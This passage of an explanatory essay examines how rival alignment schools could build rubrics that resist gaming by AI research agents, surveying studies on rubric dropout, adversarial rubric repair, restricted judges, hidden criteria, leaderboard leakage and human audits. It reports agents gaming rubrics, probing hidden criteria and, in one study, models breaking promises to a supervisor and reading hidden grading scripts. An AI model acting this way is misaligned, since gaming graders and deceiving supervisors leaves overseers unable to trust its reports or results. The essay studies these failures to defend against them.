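| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than either dropout rate, but identifying the peak would have required the stronger judge.

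The late science scores improved at all three model sizes, by up to 7 points. The medical result is less certain. The largest medical gain was in the middle-sized model, whose late score rose 3 points, from 23.2% to 26.2%. A second run with the same settings averaged 23.1%, so much of that gain may have been luck.

Economists have studied a similar idea for people. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) cites work by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how randomised rewards can reduce gaming when a job has several tasks. A worker who doesn't know which task will count has a reason to put effort into all of them. A model in training needn't reason this way, and *Rubric Dropout* offers a different explanation, based on noise. Suppose $u$ is an answer's lead over the average answer to the same prompt, in weighted points, and the system drops each criterion with probability $f$. Before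 the training algorithm rescales the scores, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on that criterion alone. The agreed weights therefore still hold on average, but a lead that depends on one heavy criterion becomes noisier. With $f = 0.5$, a four-point lead from a single criterion has a variance of 4, while the same lead from four one-point criteria has a variance of 1. Noise slows learning, so the model should be slower to pick up a trick that works on only one criterion.

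The researchers present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it is right, it creates a problem for rival schools, because the formula doesn't distinguish a trick from an achievement. The most heavily weighted criterion in the invented rubric is for a result that would matter without these particular models, so dropout would add the most noise to the success that the mathematical school most wants to encourage.

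Dropping criteria at random creates another problem when the rubric is short. The medical training rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, but the invented one has seven. If the system dropped three at random, both of the mathematical school's own criteria would be missing at one step in seven, on average. The schools could avoid this by selecting criteria at random from each school's list separately.

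They should also not use dropout on leaderboards. The invented abstract about lying meets every criterion except those two, so it would get a perfect score whenever dropout removed both. An agent that submitted it ten times, with a new selection of criteria each time, would have a 79% chance of getting at least one perfect score.

*Rubric Dropout* also tests Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group together. If two criteria reward the same thing and the system drops each independently half the time, at least one remains in 75% of steps. Dropping them as a pair reduces this to 50%. Block Dropout raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8-point gain falls to less than one point when both available runs of each method are averaged. Negotiated rubrics may well contain near-duplicates, since two schools often want the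 same safeguard but word it differently.

Both methods mainly address judge error, especially errors that an agent can exploit with a template. They don't help with a missing criterion, because selecting from an incomplete list can't add one. They also don't discourage uninformative work, because a paper that meets every criterion gets full marks whichever ones are selected.

### Attacking the rubric before signing it

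Schools can look for missing criteria while they are still free to add them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe an automated version of this, RubricArmor, which they published in October 2026. Each round runs as follows:

1. An attacking model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious fault.
2. The usual judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
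3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

In one example, a rubric gave full marks to an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted change.

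Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1% for the first drafts. On one benchmark the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the improvement came mostly from better wording.

Writing out the bad answers was important. Accuracy reached 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. Schools that want to test a draft should therefore write whole papers that exploit it, because just discussing what might go wrong is likely to find much less.

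Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the repaired rubrics. These models did best on 13 of 15 measures, often by small margins, but the researchers didn't directly measure whether the models gamed their rewards less.

Rival schools could improve on the automated attacker because they have different ideas of what a bad paper looks like. The behavioural school could submit a trivial theorem that technically "would matter without these particular models". The mathematical school could submit a careful comparison with an obvious outcome. If both schools agree that a paper is worthless, they should fix the wording that let it pass. If only one thinks so, they have found a dispute about value, which is much better to discover before signing than after the first 500 papers.

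They would also have to agree on who decides whether an attack has succeeded. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, built 169 tasks that require a conclusion the evidence can't support. One task was to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave credit for answering "0.0%", and an attacker's answer to that effect scored 100 out of 100. An honest answer explaining that nobody could calculate the probability scored 36.

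Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of the main set of tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. But the measured rate also depended heavily on the set-up used to decide which answers were dishonest. Qin and colleagues tried three set-ups on one model's rubrics for 45 hard tasks, keeping the rubrics, attacks and scores the same, and got success rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

The invented joint rubric has a similar flaw. It gives three points for estimating the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test, and none for explaining that the data can't support an estimate. An agent could earn those points with a baseless number, and a stress test would probably reveal this quickly.

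Stress tests are the best of these safeguards against missing criteria and ambiguous wording, but they find only the problems that somebody thinks to test for. Wen's team, for example, predicted none of the shortcuts its agents found. The tests can also expose uninformative work if the schools submit examples of it, although it is easier to recognise a pointless paper than to write a criterion that excludes it.

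### Giving the judge less to decide

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) addresses judge error more directly. Its method, RLR³, trains models to answer questions about images. When a criterion has a definite right answer, such as a time or a number, one model copies the value from the response and an ordinary program compares it with the correct value. A judge model assesses only the criteria that need interpretation.

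The method also limits each model's input. The model that copies out the value doesn't get the correct one, because it might copy that instead. Neither model gets the image, because a model that had it might work out the answer itself and give credit for something the response never states.

The researchers tested these restrictions on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. Two of the four kinds were especially good at earning false credit.

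| Set-up | False credit, no final answer given | False credit, response written to fool the judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 18.0% | 95.0% |
| Models also see the image | 14.1% | 18.7% | 94.9% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% | 94.6% |
| No checking program | 15.1% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same in every row, so schools that tested their judge only on normal papers would see no reason to prefer the safer set-up. The safer set-up is a moderate improvement, but nearly a fifth of the deliberate attacks still earned false credit.

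In a joint rubric, a program could confirm that the code runs, check whether registration came before the first data, and recalculate the difference between treated and untreated models. These checks would cover 6 of the invented rubric's 16 points, all for criteria that the behavioural school wanted. A judge would still have to decide whether a result has lasting importance or whether an estimate of rare failures is sound. As the behavioural criteria became harder to game, agents would have relatively more to gain from fooling the judge on the mathematical ones.

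The schools could also narrow those judgements. For instance, a judge assessing an estimate could see the derivation and the data but not the paragraph in which the agent argues for the estimate's quality. However, a judge who sees only part of a paper may miss a flaw elsewhere in it.

Yu and colleagues say rubric quality is still a bottleneck. Better checking won't add a missing criterion, and a paper can easily have working code and correct dates but still be uninformative.

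### Hiding criteria from the agent

Schools can commit to criteria without publishing them. They could give the text to a third party that runs the judge and returns only scores. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of the text, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Outsiders could later use it to confirm which version the schools had signed.

Hiding the text of the criteria does little if the agent still receives the scores. The models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gamed their rubrics even though they never saw them during training. An agent searching for higher scores can also probe the criteria deliberately. If it deletes the sentence that states a limitation and the score falls from 9/16 to 8/16, it learns that the sentence is worth a point.

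Even a hidden test with thousands of items leaks in this way, as Blum and Hardt showed in *The Ladder* (2015), a paper about machine-learning competitions. Suppose a contest hides 4,000 yes-or-no answers and tells entrants how many they got right. A cheat submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the roughly 500 that did better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each of these sets is very slightly better than chance, but the vote combines their advantages and should get about 61% on the hidden answers. On new questions it would get 50%, because the sets were chosen only for how well they matched the hidden answers.

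Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so an entrant who submits many guesses can't tell which of those that fell short were slightly lucky. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden answers, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The Ladder's error grows no faster than roughly $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$, so extra submissions increase it far less.

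The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard in a rerun of a real contest with 1,785 valid submissions. That contest had little overfitting to correct, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder doesn't harm honest entrants.

A margin larger than the judge's random variation would have made resubmission much less worthwhile for the agents that wrote Arcadia Impact's blog post. The schools would have to treat agents that share findings as one entrant, because *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also can't stop a trick that reliably fools the judge, since the trick can raise a score past the margin as easily as a real improvement can. The Ladder suits searches better than reinforcement learning, which needs a separate reward for each output.

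#### Models that try to work out what the grader wants

How well secrecy works also depends on how hard an agent tries to guess the criteria, and training may make it try harder. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, which taught one copy that OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the company's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

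The researchers then gave the models a coding task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The models could finish the task by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

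The late version's honesty depended much more on what it predicted the grader would favor than the earlier version's did. On average, the same trend appeared across 14 coding tests involving harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

Some of these models also searched for grading files or read them in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal this behavior. One model found a hidden grading script and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it.

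Hiding the criteria won't stop an agent that has learned to guess what its graders reward, and rival alignment schools have published a great deal about what they value. Secrecy could even make the scores harder to interpret, because an agent might be honest only where it suspects that a hidden criterion covers honesty. Højmark and colleagues have shown that training can produce this tendency, but their evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or uncertain on some of them. We don't know how strong the tendency is in the agents that now do alignment research.

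#### Whether secrecy is worth having

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that gaming is rarely a good reason to hide the criteria for decisions about people. Good criteria are hard to game, and publishing poor ones may help people who were wrongly rejected as much as it helps the undeserving, if the criteria wrongly reject people about as often as they wrongly accept them.

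The proviso fails badly for models trained against a weak judge. Late in the medical run without dropout, the weak judge in *Rubric Dropout* wrongly credited about 42% of criteria and wrongly refused only 2.5%. But the argument's other point, that disclosure makes decision-makers accountable, applies well to rival schools, whose members will want to know what they have agreed to.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of research on people who adapt to the rules used to judge them, discusses the "price of opacity", the difference in error between a hidden rule and a published one. Hiding a rule can either increase or reduce error.

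Secrecy is most promising for criteria that never affect the reward, as with the held-out tests in the Anthropic studies. Each school could seal its own list of criteria, including any that its rival had refused to accept, and a third party could apply the lists once at the end of a run. The schools wouldn't have to negotiate these criteria. The results could show that a missing criterion had mattered, or that the judge had been too generous, but they wouldn't prevent either problem. The lists would also catch uninformative work only if a school had described it in advance.

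### Auditing papers without the rubric

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested whether a rising rubric score reflected real progress by having two judges from different model families mark answers without seeing the training rubric. The judges confirmed the improvement, but in a similar check, Mahmoud's panel preferred the untrained model's medical answers. Such checks are worth running because the result can go either way. However, the two judges had a reference answer to compare with, and new alignment research doesn't come with one.

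People from both schools are the natural auditors for a joint rubric. They would read a random sample of papers and say what they learned. Chen's agents proposed 1,601 methods. Auditing 5% of them, with one reviewer from each school and six hours per review, would take 960 hours, or about half a year of one person's work. If the reviewers found 8 worthless papers among the 80, the true share could still be from about 5% to 18%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not to compare two similar agents.

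Audits can catch all three failures, because a reviewer isn't limited to the listed criteria, but using them to deter gaming is harder. Suppose an agent gains an extra 1/16 of a point by adding an empty statement of limitations, and reviewers audit one paper in twenty. The penalty would have to exceed 1.25 points to deter this, which is more than a paper's maximum score. Penalties would also bring back the problem of rewarding agents for whatever reviewers approve of. It seems better to keep audit results out of the reward and use them to decide when to stop a run or amend a criterion.

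The reviewers will also disagree, since they no longer have the rubric that was meant to settle their differences. Suppose the behavioural reviewers reject 20 of the 80 papers and the mathematical reviewers reject 50, including 15 that both groups reject. If one school's rejection is enough, 55 papers fail, but if both schools must reject a paper, only 15 do. Choosing between these rules would reopen much of the original negotiation.

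The schools can avoid most of that argument by acting only on the 15. Two reviewers with opposite views of alignment can agree that a paper taught them nothing without agreeing on what a good paper would have been. A school might still claim to have learned nothing from a result it dislikes. To discourage this, the organisers could show reviewers each paper's design and record their forecasts before revealing the result. A reviewer who gave that result a 20% chance couldn't plausibly say afterwards that it was obvious.
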